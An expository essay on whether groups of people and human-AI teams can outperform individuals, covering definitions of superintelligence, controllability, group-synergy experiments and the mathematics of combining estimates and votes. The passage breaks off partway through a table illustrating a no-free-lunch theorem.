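# Human groups and human-machine teams: superhuman capability and how controllable it is

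## What counts as superhuman, and what counts as control?

A group of people can know more than any of its members, work on several parts of a job at once and catch mistakes that one person would miss. Computers can search and calculate much faster than people, and recent AI can also write and plan much faster. Researchers in psychology, engineering and AI have asked how far groups of people, and teams that mix people with machines, can outdo a single person, and who can control them. The answers depend heavily on what "superhuman" and "control" mean, since people use both words in several ways.

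### Systems and yardsticks

The comparison covers four kinds of system: one person, a group of people, a hybrid team, and AI alone. A hybrid team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task, where both affect the result. For example, an accountant and software that picks out invoices that look fraudulent form a hybrid team, but an accountant with a calculator hardly counts as one. "AI alone" means that no person takes part while the work goes on, although somebody built the system and gave it the task. The system may consist of many AI agents (programs that act on their own towards a goal) rather than one.

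Whether any of these counts as superhuman depends on the human level used for comparison. The usual choices are a typical person, the best individual, and a large group of experts. A pocket calculator beats the typical person at arithmetic. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat world-class players, which puts it above the best individuals at that game. Exceeding everything a large research field could achieve together is much harder.

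A group can do better than a typical person and still do worse than its best member. Psychologists call it weak synergy when a team does better than the average of its members, and strong synergy when it does better than its best member (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022, *Collective intelligence in teams*). If three friends would score 8, 10 and 15 on a quiz individually but score 14 together, they have only weak synergy and would have done better to let the third friend answer.

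The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described three ways a mind could be superhuman. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that is beyond other animals.

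Groups and hybrid teams are candidates for the collective form, which works best on tasks that people can split into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Group members also spend time communicating, which a single fast mind largely avoids. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, so the differences matter most for what a system can do directly. His wording also rules out today's organisations, because a present-day company is itself a current cognitive system and so cannot vastly outperform all of them.

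*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper compares ASI with collectives because one AI system may run as millions of copies in parallel, and a comparison with single people would require deciding whether the copies are one individual or many. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size. Real organisations fall below this standard because of process loss, the potential a group loses through poor coordination, poor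 listening or lack of effort.

Genewein and colleagues also say that an ASI should reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. They liken such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 experts, for example, the ASI would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

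A human standard without a date would rise along with the machines, because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could build an ASI first and let it solve the problem, and then nothing could ever count as superhuman. The definition prevents this by fixing the tools at 2010. As a result, a hybrid team whose members use current AI can in principle exceed the human standard, but a group of people with 2010 tools cannot, because the best such group is the standard.

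A system can be very capable and still fall short of this bar. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one field. A system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, but did not exceed them, would be somewhere between AGI and ASI.

Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. They expected this to be a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, because people who use AI might still add something long after the machine had overtaken unaided experts. Their main worry was that the definition invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. Even if people could contribute no more thinking to the result, they would still be needed to use the system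 for things that people find useful and worthwhile. This seems a better objection to the name than to the test. The test measures whether people still add anything, which a comparison with experts equipped as in 2010 does not.

### Hybrid teams before modern AI

The idea that people and computers together might outdo either alone is much older than computers that can hold a conversation. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) described trying to keep track of what he did during his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, converting data. Once, he spent several hours putting six experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. Licklider knew that one man's record of his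 own work was weak evidence, but the division of labour he proposed is still familiar. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between.

He distinguished this partnership from tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and from largely automatic systems in which people do whatever the engineers could not automate. He did not expect the partnership to last forever. Machines might well outdo the brain at most things eventually, but only after a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He suggested 15 years for this interim, but said it might be 10 or 500.

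Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as raising a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. The means included physical tools, language, methods of work and training, so a computer was only one of several. He thought intelligence comes mostly from organisation, because simple parts arranged well can do what none of them does separately. On this view, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person with tools and methods. If he was right, testing the person and the machine separately can miss what they can do together.

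Engelbart expected teams to gain even more than individuals. In his report, a character in a fictional dialogue claims that three people at linked computers are more than three times as effective as one person with the same equipment, and perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Engelbart wrote the dialogue to illustrate his proposals, and the numbers are not research results.

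Three decades later the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated augmentation as a route to superhuman intelligence in its own right. He listed four routes:

- computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that one may reasonably call the user superhuman;
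- biological improvement of the human brain.

The networks and the interfaces both combine people and machines, an approach Vinge called intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test, though he reported no trial. His suggestions included letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and using office networks to build human teams that are more effective than their individual members.

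Vinge also made a distinction similar to Bostrom's later one between speed and quality. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running very fast, and "strong superhumanity" is something more. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at any speed, would add up to any human insight. The same doubt applies to a large crowd of people who all lack the same idea.

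### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a particular hybrid team lives up to these hopes depends on what one compares it with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a statistical synthesis of 106 experiments, separate two comparisons. Human augmentation means that the people and the AI together do better than the people alone. Synergy means that they do better than the people alone and also better than the AI alone, which makes it the counterpart of strong synergy in human groups. With H for the score of the people alone, A for that of the AI alone and T for that of the team:

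- augmentation: T > H
- synergy: T > max(H, A)

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, in a separate task, classified images of birds. Both tasks used the same design and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | People alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Together (T) | T compared with H | T compared with the better of H and A |
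|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The human-machine team showed both augmentation and synergy on the bird task, but only augmentation on the hotel reviews, where the machine alone was more accurate than the team. Comparing each team only with the people in it would make both look like successes, with the hotel reviews as the greater one.

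Which comparison matters depends on the choices open to whoever runs the team. Where law, ethics or safety requires a person in the process, AI alone is not an option and augmentation is the useful measure. Otherwise, they could use either people or AI alone, whichever does better, so only synergy justifies using a team on performance grounds. The two measures still differ with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, put the average team 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people or AI.

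In the same notation, the test of human obsolescence is whether T is about equal to A on virtually everything, even when the team includes a large group of people. With the hotel reviews, T was lower than A, which the phrase "people add nothing" does not cover. People can also make results worse, perhaps by overruling the machine when it is right.

Other writers use these terms differently. Engelbart took "synergism" from a dictionary, where it meant a total effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. That definition does not work for accuracy, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, because 81 and 73 per cent already add up to more than that. In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) use "hybrid intelligence" only for combinations of people and AI that achieve better results than either could have reached separately, and in which both keep improving by learning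 from each other. The hotel-review team would not meet that definition, although it was a hybrid team.

### Predictability and two kinds of control

Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what a system will do, including in new situations. New situations are the hard part, because almost any system looks predictable on a routine day. Someone who has watched a purchasing department handle a thousand ordinary orders may have little idea what it will do when its main supplier goes bankrupt.

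Controllability is how reliably someone can direct a system, correct it and stop it when its behaviour is unwanted. It often goes together with predictability, but a train with failed brakes is easy to predict and very hard to stop. A strong chess program's owner can close it at any time, even though its opponent cannot foresee its moves, since otherwise he could play as well as it does. Being able to stop a system is also much less than being able to direct it, because shutting a machine down does not make it do its job properly.

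When judging whether a hybrid team is controllable, it matters a great deal who would control it. Licklider noted in passing that a man-made system is meant to help people outside it, then turned to the operators inside. The same boundary separates control from inside, which a team's people have over its machines, from control from outside, which law, customers, rivals, suppliers or the public have over the team as a whole.

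In a criminal group, the members can have strong control over an operation while outsiders have very little. Suppose five people run a fraud with software that writes to the victims, sorts the replies and moves the money. The software does exactly what the five want. They check its work, can change its instructions within a minute and can switch it off. The victims, the banks and the police do not know who the members are and cannot give the software orders. To stop the operation, they would first have to find the group or cut off its accounts. The police also cannot predict whom the group will target next week, though its members can. More obedient software would make things worse for everyone outside the group, because the fraud would go wrong less often.

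Control can also be strong, though slow, from outside a system and weak from inside it. For example, an inspector may have the power to close a chemical plant with one letter, while the operators in its control room cannot keep up with its automatic system.

The argument that a hybrid team is safe because a person can always switch the machine off is about control from inside the team, and it applies to the fraudsters too. Vinge saw a similar problem in his own proposals. Software that keeps a team's discussion on course would, in a political meeting, "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules", and one of his reviewers warned him that amplifying the intelligence of individuals creates a "rather sinister elite".

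## When do groups of people outdo their best member?

Groups of people usually do better than their average member but worse than their best one. Most exceptions involve work that members can divide, or problems where everyone can see that an answer is right once somebody has found it.

### How a group gains and loses

The most obvious gain comes from dividing the labour. Ten people can search ten archives in the time one person needs for one, and people who specialise learn their own part better than anyone could learn the whole. Members also pool what they know, so a doctor who has never seen a rare disease may be able to ask a colleague who has. They check one another's work too. Suppose each of three proofreaders misses 30 per cent of errors. If their mistakes were independent, only 2.7 per cent of errors would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In practice more would, because an error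 that is hard for one reader to spot tends to be hard for the others too.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner, in his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*, put process loss into a simple equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it made the best possible use of its members' abilities and time. A group wastes some of it when two people do the same work, or when the others don't listen to the member with the right answer. People also tend to put in less effort when they share the result with others, which psychologists call social loafing. A group therefore beats its best member only if its potential exceeds that member's performance by more than these process losses.

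Brainstorming shows how large the loss can be. Janssens and colleagues review an experiment in which 12 groups of Yale students came up with significantly fewer ideas than students who worked separately and then pooled their lists. Only one person in a group can talk at a time, so the others have to listen, wait and remember their ideas.

Coordination also gets harder as a group grows, because the number of possible links between members grows faster than the number of members. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, which is 45 for 10 people and 1,225 for 50. Organisations avoid most of these links by having people report to a manager. If one coordinator deals with everybody else, 50 people need only 49 links, but then everything has to pass through one person, who may misunderstand it or be too busy to read it.

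Even pairs can lose more than they gain by working together. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) reports one comparison in which people who identified species alone became more efficient during the test, while comparable pairs became slightly less efficient (average changes of 0.56 and −0.23). Pairs in which one member had general training and the other had targeted training did not differ significantly from the people working alone.

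### Codes and room plans

Three people are more likely than one to include someone very good, even if they never meet. To test whether working together helps, researchers therefore compare a group with a "nominal group", which is the same number of people working separately.

*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin and colleagues, 2006) used this comparison with a code-breaking task. Each of ten letters stood for one of ten numbers. On every trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters and received the answer in letters. For example, if A stood for 3, D for 5 and H for 8, the answer to A + D would be H. They then proposed a hypothesis about the code and learned whether it was correct. Individuals and groups of two to five people each solved two such problems. Janssens and colleagues report that there were 40 groups of each size, all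 made up of University of Illinois students.

Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. Pairs did no better than two separate people, Scientific American reported, and groups of four or five had no advantage over groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found that groups of three also beat the best individuals at arithmetic puzzles in which letters replace digits.

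The larger groups in Laughlin's experiment also proposed more complex equations, and a well-chosen complex equation can reveal more about the code in a single trial. The task also suited groups because a member with a good idea did not have to win an argument. The others could follow the reasoning, and the next answer would show whether it was right. In much office and committee work, ideas can't be checked this way.

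In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) used a task whose difficulty they could adjust. Participants assigned students to rooms to maximise the students' total happiness with their rooms, while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbours". An easy problem had 6 students, 4 rooms and 2 rules, and a very hard one had 18 students, 8 rooms and 18 rules.

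In the experiment, 1,200 people first solved five problems alone, to measure each person's skill. Then 828 of them solved five more, either alone or in one of 197 groups of three. Group members could chat by text and could move different students at the same time. The researchers compared these groups with one person picked from each nominal group of three, either at random or because that person had earlier been the best scorer, the fastest or the most efficient (score divided by time taken). This standard is realistic because a manager choosing the best person for a job also has to rely on past results.

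The groups' work was better than that of a randomly chosen individual but slightly worse than the best scorer's, regardless of how hard the problems were. The gap between the groups and the best scorer was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Groups were no faster than a typical person on the simpler problems, but they were as fast as the fastest individual on the hardest ones. They were much less efficient than the individuals chosen for comparison on easy problems, but more efficient than all of them on the hardest.

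Because the software recorded every move, Almaatouq and colleagues could see where the time went.

| Stage | Groups compared with people alone | Did difficulty matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first solution | Faster | No |
| First to best solution | Slower than the fastest people on the easiest problem, faster on the hardest | Yes |
| Best to final solution | Slower: they went on trying alternatives | No |
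| Final solution to handing it in | Slower: they had to agree that they were done | No |

The delays at the end lasted about the same time on every problem, but groups saved more time in the search as problems got harder. Overall, working together was slower on easy problems and faster on hard ones.

The groups also tried more arrangements than the individuals, and more varied ones, but the best arrangement they found was no better than the best scorer's. About 14 per cent of the time, the groups submitted an arrangement worse than the best they had found, compared with about 6 per cent for the best scorers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest giving one member the authority to end the discussion, and letting groups save their best solution and return to it.

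These results are less favourable to groups than they may seem, because speed was measured in elapsed minutes. Three people who are "as fast as the fastest individual" use three times as much working time as that individual would alone. If the other two have something else useful to do, their manager might still prefer to give the job to one person. The group makes more sense when meeting the deadline is worth the extra wages.

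Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, gave room-assignment problems to 85 people, most of them students, and found nearly the opposite pattern. On easy problems, groups of three on a video call achieved 100 per cent of the possible score and individuals achieved 94 per cent. On harder problems, groups achieved 90 per cent and individuals 94 per cent. The researchers conclude that collaboration reduced performance on the harder problems, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.052).

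The study is too small to overturn the earlier one. It had planned for 152 participants, but each group condition had only 21 people, in seven groups. The analysis counted them as 21 people even though each group gave one joint answer. The "hard" problems, with 8 students, 6 rooms and 8 rules, were far easier than the hardest in the 2021 experiment, and nobody measured the time taken. Nederhand and colleagues suspect that video calls are more demanding than text chat, or that some members leaned back and let others work. The shared screen seems to me a more likely explanation than the video itself, because one member operated it for the whole group. Members therefore could not move different students at the same time and lost much of the benefit of dividing the work.

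### How common are the exceptions?

Measuring how often groups beat their best member takes more than two puzzles. *The Task Space*, a 2026 paper in *Management Science*, reports an experiment with 20 tasks selected from 102 in the research literature. Each task had an easy, a medium and a hard version. The 1,231 participants worked alone or in groups of three or six.

Groups beat a randomly chosen member of a nominal group on 19 of the 20 tasks, but they beat the best member on 5. They beat the best member in 26 per cent of cases when every combination of task, difficulty and group size is counted separately. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best member's to 60 per cent better.

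Groups did particularly well at constructing words from a limited set and at one of the memory tasks. They had no advantage at judging the direction of moving dots or at Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions. On room assignment, they beat the average person but not the best one, and their advantage over the average person again grew with difficulty. But groups did relatively worse at Whac-a-Mole as it became harder, so it isn't safe to assume that a group is the better choice whenever a task is hard.

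The usual task categories did not predict these results well. A standard scheme classes both writing an advertisement and constructing words as "generating" tasks, but groups beat the best individual only at constructing words. The researchers instead described each task by 24 features, such as whether members can usefully work on separate parts and whether others would recognise a correct answer. A statistical model using these features predicted the results on five new tasks significantly better than models based on the older categories.

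Groups that only equal their best member are also common. In one experiment in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, 79 groups of about four people scored 9.8 points above their average member and 0.01 points above their best. The difference from the best member varied widely between groups, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so some groups clearly beat their best member and others clearly fell short. A group that equals its best member may still be useful to an organisation that doesn't know who that member is.

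### Are some groups good at everything?

Some groups may be generally better than others, just as some people do well on most kinds of mental test. The psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed this in 2010, after two studies of 192 groups in total. In the first, each group brainstormed uses for a brick, solved abstract reasoning puzzles, judged a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the differences in performance.

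The 43 per cent is easy to overrate. If k tasks all correlate equally with one another, at r, the first factor accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five completely unrelated tasks, the first factor would still account for 20 per cent of the variance, and 43 per cent corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of about 0.29. Groups that do well on one task therefore tend to do well on others, but a group can easily be good at brainstorming and poor at typing. Psychologists find a similar pattern in individuals, where the first factor typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent.

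The factor predicted how well groups later played draughts against a computer (correlation 0.52) and, less strongly, how well they did on an architectural design task (0.28). *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that it had only a weak correlation with the members' average intelligence (0.15). Groups scored higher when their members took turns speaking more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test.

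Woolley and her collaborators have repeated the main result several times. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, tested 68 groups of four. The first factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in groups that met face to face and 41 per cent in groups that used only text chat. The eyes test predicted performance equally well in both, even though the online members never saw one another. A meta-analysis of 22 studies with 1,356 groups by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others put the share at 44 per cent and found that how members worked together was the strongest predictor. However, it left out independent studies and covered only the team's own, about half of which were unpublished.

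Independent results are much more mixed. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, summarise several of them:

- Credé and Howardson reanalysed six studies and found that the factor explained little of the variation in performance.
- Barlow and Dennis found no dominant factor in online groups that communicated by text.
- Bates and Gupta did find a general factor, but the members' individual intelligence explained most of it.
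- Graf-Drasch and colleagues, in a meta-analysis, found the factor only on well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one correct answer.

Defenders of the factor replied that Credé and Howardson had misunderstood how the tasks were scored. Rowe and colleagues tested 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. The two factors resembled the familiar distinction between acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems, but 29 groups are very few for choosing between such models. The eyes test is also a doubtful measure of social skill, because it partly measures vocabulary.

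I take this to mean that groups which cooperate well tend to do somewhat better on many tasks, and that a single general group ability remains unproven. Even if one were well established, it would only rank groups against each other, so the highest-scoring group might still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

### Work that splits and work that does not

In the Arbital essay *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used two thought experiments to explain why large organisations are superhuman at some things and not others. He wrote that the best passenger aircraft Boeing could design would probably be far superior to the best any one of its engineers could design. But he thought that a company the size of Microsoft, playing Go in 2010, before computers were strong at the game, would probably not have played much better than if it had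 let its strongest player choose the moves, and so would have lost to the world champion.

Engineers can divide the design of an airliner into parts. One team can design the wing while another works on the engines and a third on the cockpit, as long as they agree early on how the parts will fit together. The teams can also test their work separately, in a wind tunnel or on a test bench. The design requires more knowledge than one person could learn in a lifetime, so the group's potential is far above its best member's, and the group can outdo that member even with a large process loss.

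A hundred employees choosing a Go move could also divide the work by each examining a different candidate move, but somebody would still have to compare the resulting positions, which is the hard part of the game. If ninety weaker players disagree with the strongest one, the company has no quick way to tell who is right. Adding employees therefore produces more analysis without making the final judgement much better.

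Most real work lies between these examples. Janssens and colleagues describe a study of 29 software teams in Germany in which having experts on a team predicted its performance a year later, even after accounting for the team's average expertise. Software is easier to split into parts than a Go game, but the best members still matter a great deal, perhaps because a few design decisions affect everything else.

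### A chess game, a proof and a forecasting tournament

Three much larger groups offer a rough test of Yudkowsky's distinction, though none of them had the careful comparisons of a laboratory experiment.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a single game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four strong young players published recommendations, anyone could discuss them on a forum, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Each side had about a day per move. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, gradually became the team's unofficial coordinator. She collected analysis from the forum and turned it into recommendations that voters followed for most of the game.

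Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but the game was close for a long time, and he said he had put more effort into it than into any other. The World did not beat the best individual player, but it probably played better than any of its own regular contributors would have, since Krush and the other advisers were well below Kasparov's level. Nobody can say how much of this came from cooperation, because the slow pace allowed deeper analysis and many participants used chess programs. Their use of programs made the World partly a hybrid team by this report's definitions.

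Voting also hurt the World's play late in the game, when Krush's recommendation did not reach the website in time and the voters chose a move that made Kasparov's win easier. A single player who had done the analysis would not have had to send it to voters, so this was a process loss in Steiner's sense.

The first Polymath project, in 2009, was much smaller. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large grids. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991, but by less elementary methods. Participants posted short comments, including half-formed ideas, instead of working alone for weeks. Gowers and others wrote regular summaries. After 37 days and about 800 substantive comments from 27 people, Gowers announced that the main problem was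 probably solved. The group later published a complete proof.

Gowers said that, compared with ordinary research, the project was like driving a car instead of pushing it. He and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists, were among the strongest mathematicians taking part, so his impression that the group was faster than he would have been is some evidence that it outdid its best members. But nobody gave Gowers or Tao the same problem to solve alone, and several later Polymath projects ended without solving theirs. The success fits the laboratory results in one respect, because mathematicians can explore different approaches at once and can usually agree fairly quickly on whether a proposed step works.

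The Good Judgment Project provides better numbers. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran it from 2011 to 2015 as part of a forecasting tournament for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, wars and changes in exchange rates. The researchers randomly assigned some to work alone and others to teams of about a dozen, whose members shared information and argued on a website. Each team member still gave a separate forecast, and the project combined these forecasts.

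In the first year the teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*. The project then put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. They became about 50 per cent more accurate than before, even though people chosen for an exceptionally good year normally do slightly worse in the next, because some of their success was luck. The improvement cannot all be due to teamwork, since the new title and the company of other keen forecasters probably made them work harder.

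These figures show that teams beat the average individual, but not that a team beat its own best forecaster. Testing that would require comparing each team with that person working alone on the same questions. Ordinary teams also beat the combined forecast of people who had worked separately, but only by about 10 per cent, so combining separate forecasts provides much of a group's advantage without any discussion.

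## Why might people and machines together beat both?

A hybrid team can beat both its people and its machines if the two make different mistakes and the team can tell which of them to believe. Researchers have worked out how much each condition matters, mostly for cases where a rule combines separate answers without any discussion. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, call this the wisdom of crowds and distinguish it from the work of groups whose members interact. The results therefore leave out most of the process losses that come from working together.

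### Averaging estimates

When several people or programs estimate a number, their errors partly cancel in the average. An identity gives the exact amount:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average, so it measures how much the guessers disagree. Suppose the true value is 100 and the guesses are 90, 120 and 104. Their squared errors are 100, 400 and 16, which average 172. The average guess is 104.67, and the variance around it is 150.2. The squared error of the average is therefore 172 − 150.2 = 21.8.

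Since a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the group's average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guessers. The group may still do worse than its best guesser. Here the third guesser alone has a squared error of only 16. With the same average squared error, the guesses would have needed a variance above 156 for the group to beat that.

The social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem. More disagreement does not necessarily make a group more accurate, because changing a guess changes both terms. If the third guesser says 140 instead of 104, the variance rises from 150 to 422, but the average squared error rises from 172 to 700, so the squared error of the average rises from 22 to 278. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, also argues that ability and diversity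 play unequal roles in the identity, and that Page made a basic mathematical error in using it to advocate diversity.

For one person and one program, it is easy to work out when a simple average helps. Suppose neither is consistently too high or too low. Let s be the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of the better one, t that of the worse one, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The average beats the better one only if

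t / s < √(3 + ρ²) − ρ

If a person's and a machine's errors are independent, the simple average of their estimates beats both as long as the worse one's typical error is less than 1.73 times the better one's. That limit falls to 1.30 when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 1.11 when it is 0.8. A program that learned from a valuer's past estimates may share many of the valuer's errors, so averaging the two could be pointless even if the program is nearly as accurate.

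### Counting and weighing votes

On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote can work much as an average does. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is more accurate than any one voter if the voters err independently and all have the same chance, above one half, of being right. If three such voters are each right 80 per cent of the time, all three are right in 51.2 per cent of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4 per cent, so the majority is right in 89.6 per cent.

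The result changes when one voter is much better than the others. If two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time join an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the majority is right in only 88.9 per cent of cases. When both people disagree with the AI, they overrule it, which corrects a mistake in 2.45 per cent of cases but rejects a right answer in 8.55 per cent.

Giving better voters more weight solves this problem. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is the logarithm of the odds:

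weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The weights can be added because the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply. The AI has a weight of 2.94 and each person 0.85, so two people (1.69) or three (2.54) cannot outvote the AI. Four who agree with each other against the AI have a combined weight of 3.39 and do outvote it, and in such cases they are right about 61 per cent of the time. An AI with four people is right 95.4 per cent of the time under these weights, against 90.3 per cent under a simple majority. Adding the four people therefore raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the AI alone.

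Even this small gain depends on the people making independent mistakes. Suppose all four give the same answer in some share of cases, perhaps because they read the same misleading report, and judge independently in the rest. If that share is 10 per cent, the team falls to 92.9 per cent, below the AI alone, because the same weights still count one mistake repeated by four people as four separate pieces of evidence. The gain disappears at a share of about 2 per cent, which in this model is also the correlation between the people's errors.

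A single correlation does not fully describe shared errors, however. Suppose three voters answer ten questions and each gets eight right. If no two of them miss the same question, the majority gets all ten right. If each pair shares one mistake that the third voter does not make, the majority misses three questions and scores 70 per cent, which is worse than any voter alone. Predicting how well a vote will do therefore requires knowing which voters err together, as well as how often each one errs.

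### How different may their accuracy be?

Simple voting also ignores how sure each member is about a particular case. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a model that uses this information. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, bear and boat, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs classified the same 4,800 images. Separate software then combined the answers of two people, two programs, or one of each.

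The model assumes that a person or program gives every category a score. The right category scores higher on average, but noise sometimes pushes a wrong one above it. Let h be the average advantage of the right category for a person, divided by the size of the noise, and let m be the same for a program. A pair's accuracy depends on h, m and the correlation ρ between its members' noise, through a quantity r:

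- two people: r = h √(2 / (1 + ρ_HH))
- two programs: r = m √(2 / (1 + ρ_MM))
- one of each: r = √((h² + m² − 2ρ_HM hm) / (1 − ρ_HM²))

The pair with the highest r is the most accurate. Steyvers and colleagues use the term complementarity only when a mixed pair is more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of programs. In the model, this is harder to achieve than synergy, because pairing two people or two programs also improves accuracy.

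They used correlations of 0.33 between a person and a program, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two programs, which roughly matched their data. The same formulas can be applied to a simpler task with two equally likely categories. If every person and program is 85 per cent accurate alone, two programs together reach 86.9 per cent and two people reach 87.5 per cent. A mixed pair reaches 89.8 per cent because its members share fewer mistakes.

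If the program stays at 85 per cent accuracy, the mixed pair beats both two programs and two people only while the person is between about 77 and 91 per cent accurate. Below that range, a second program would help more than the person does, and above it, a second person would help more than the program. If the errors of people and programs were uncorrelated, the range would widen to about 67 to 98 per cent.

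Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern in 320 comparisons using the real images. Mixed pairs beat both alternatives only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. A person paired with AlexNet, an older program, sometimes failed to beat two people because AlexNet was too inaccurate. But the less accurate partner, whether person or program, could still be useful.

Outside the band, a mixed pair in the model is no worse than its better member, because the software can weight each member by its reliability and so give the weaker one little weight. Higher correlation can even help when the two differ greatly in ability. The weaker member's score then contains little information about the right answer, but the software can use it to estimate and remove some of the noise in the stronger member's.

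Confidence ratings matter because they help show which member to believe on a given image. On the most distorted images, the software was 63.6 per cent accurate when it used only the category each member had chosen, and 74.8 per cent accurate when it also used both members' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse. It learned how to do this from images with known answers, and a manager who has just bought an AI system usually has no such records.

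### There is no free lunch

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether a good rule for combining answers from calibrated predictors could do without such records. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 75 per cent, the event happens in 75 per cent, and likewise for every other probability. Its probabilities therefore show how far to trust its answers. On yes-or-no questions, it gets the most answers right by choosing "yes" when its probability is above 50 per cent and "no" when it is below.

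Peng and colleagues considered every deterministic rule that turns two or more such probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident predictor. They proved that any such rule will, in some situations, be less accurate than the least accurate predictor, unless it essentially always defers to the same predictor. They call this a "no free lunch" theorem after a 1997 result by Wolpert and Macready, who showed that an optimisation method that does well on some problems must do worse on others.

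In an example adapted from their proof, a doctor and an AI each give the probability that a patient is ill.

| Patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75% | 100% | 6 |
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 1 |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 6 |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 0 |
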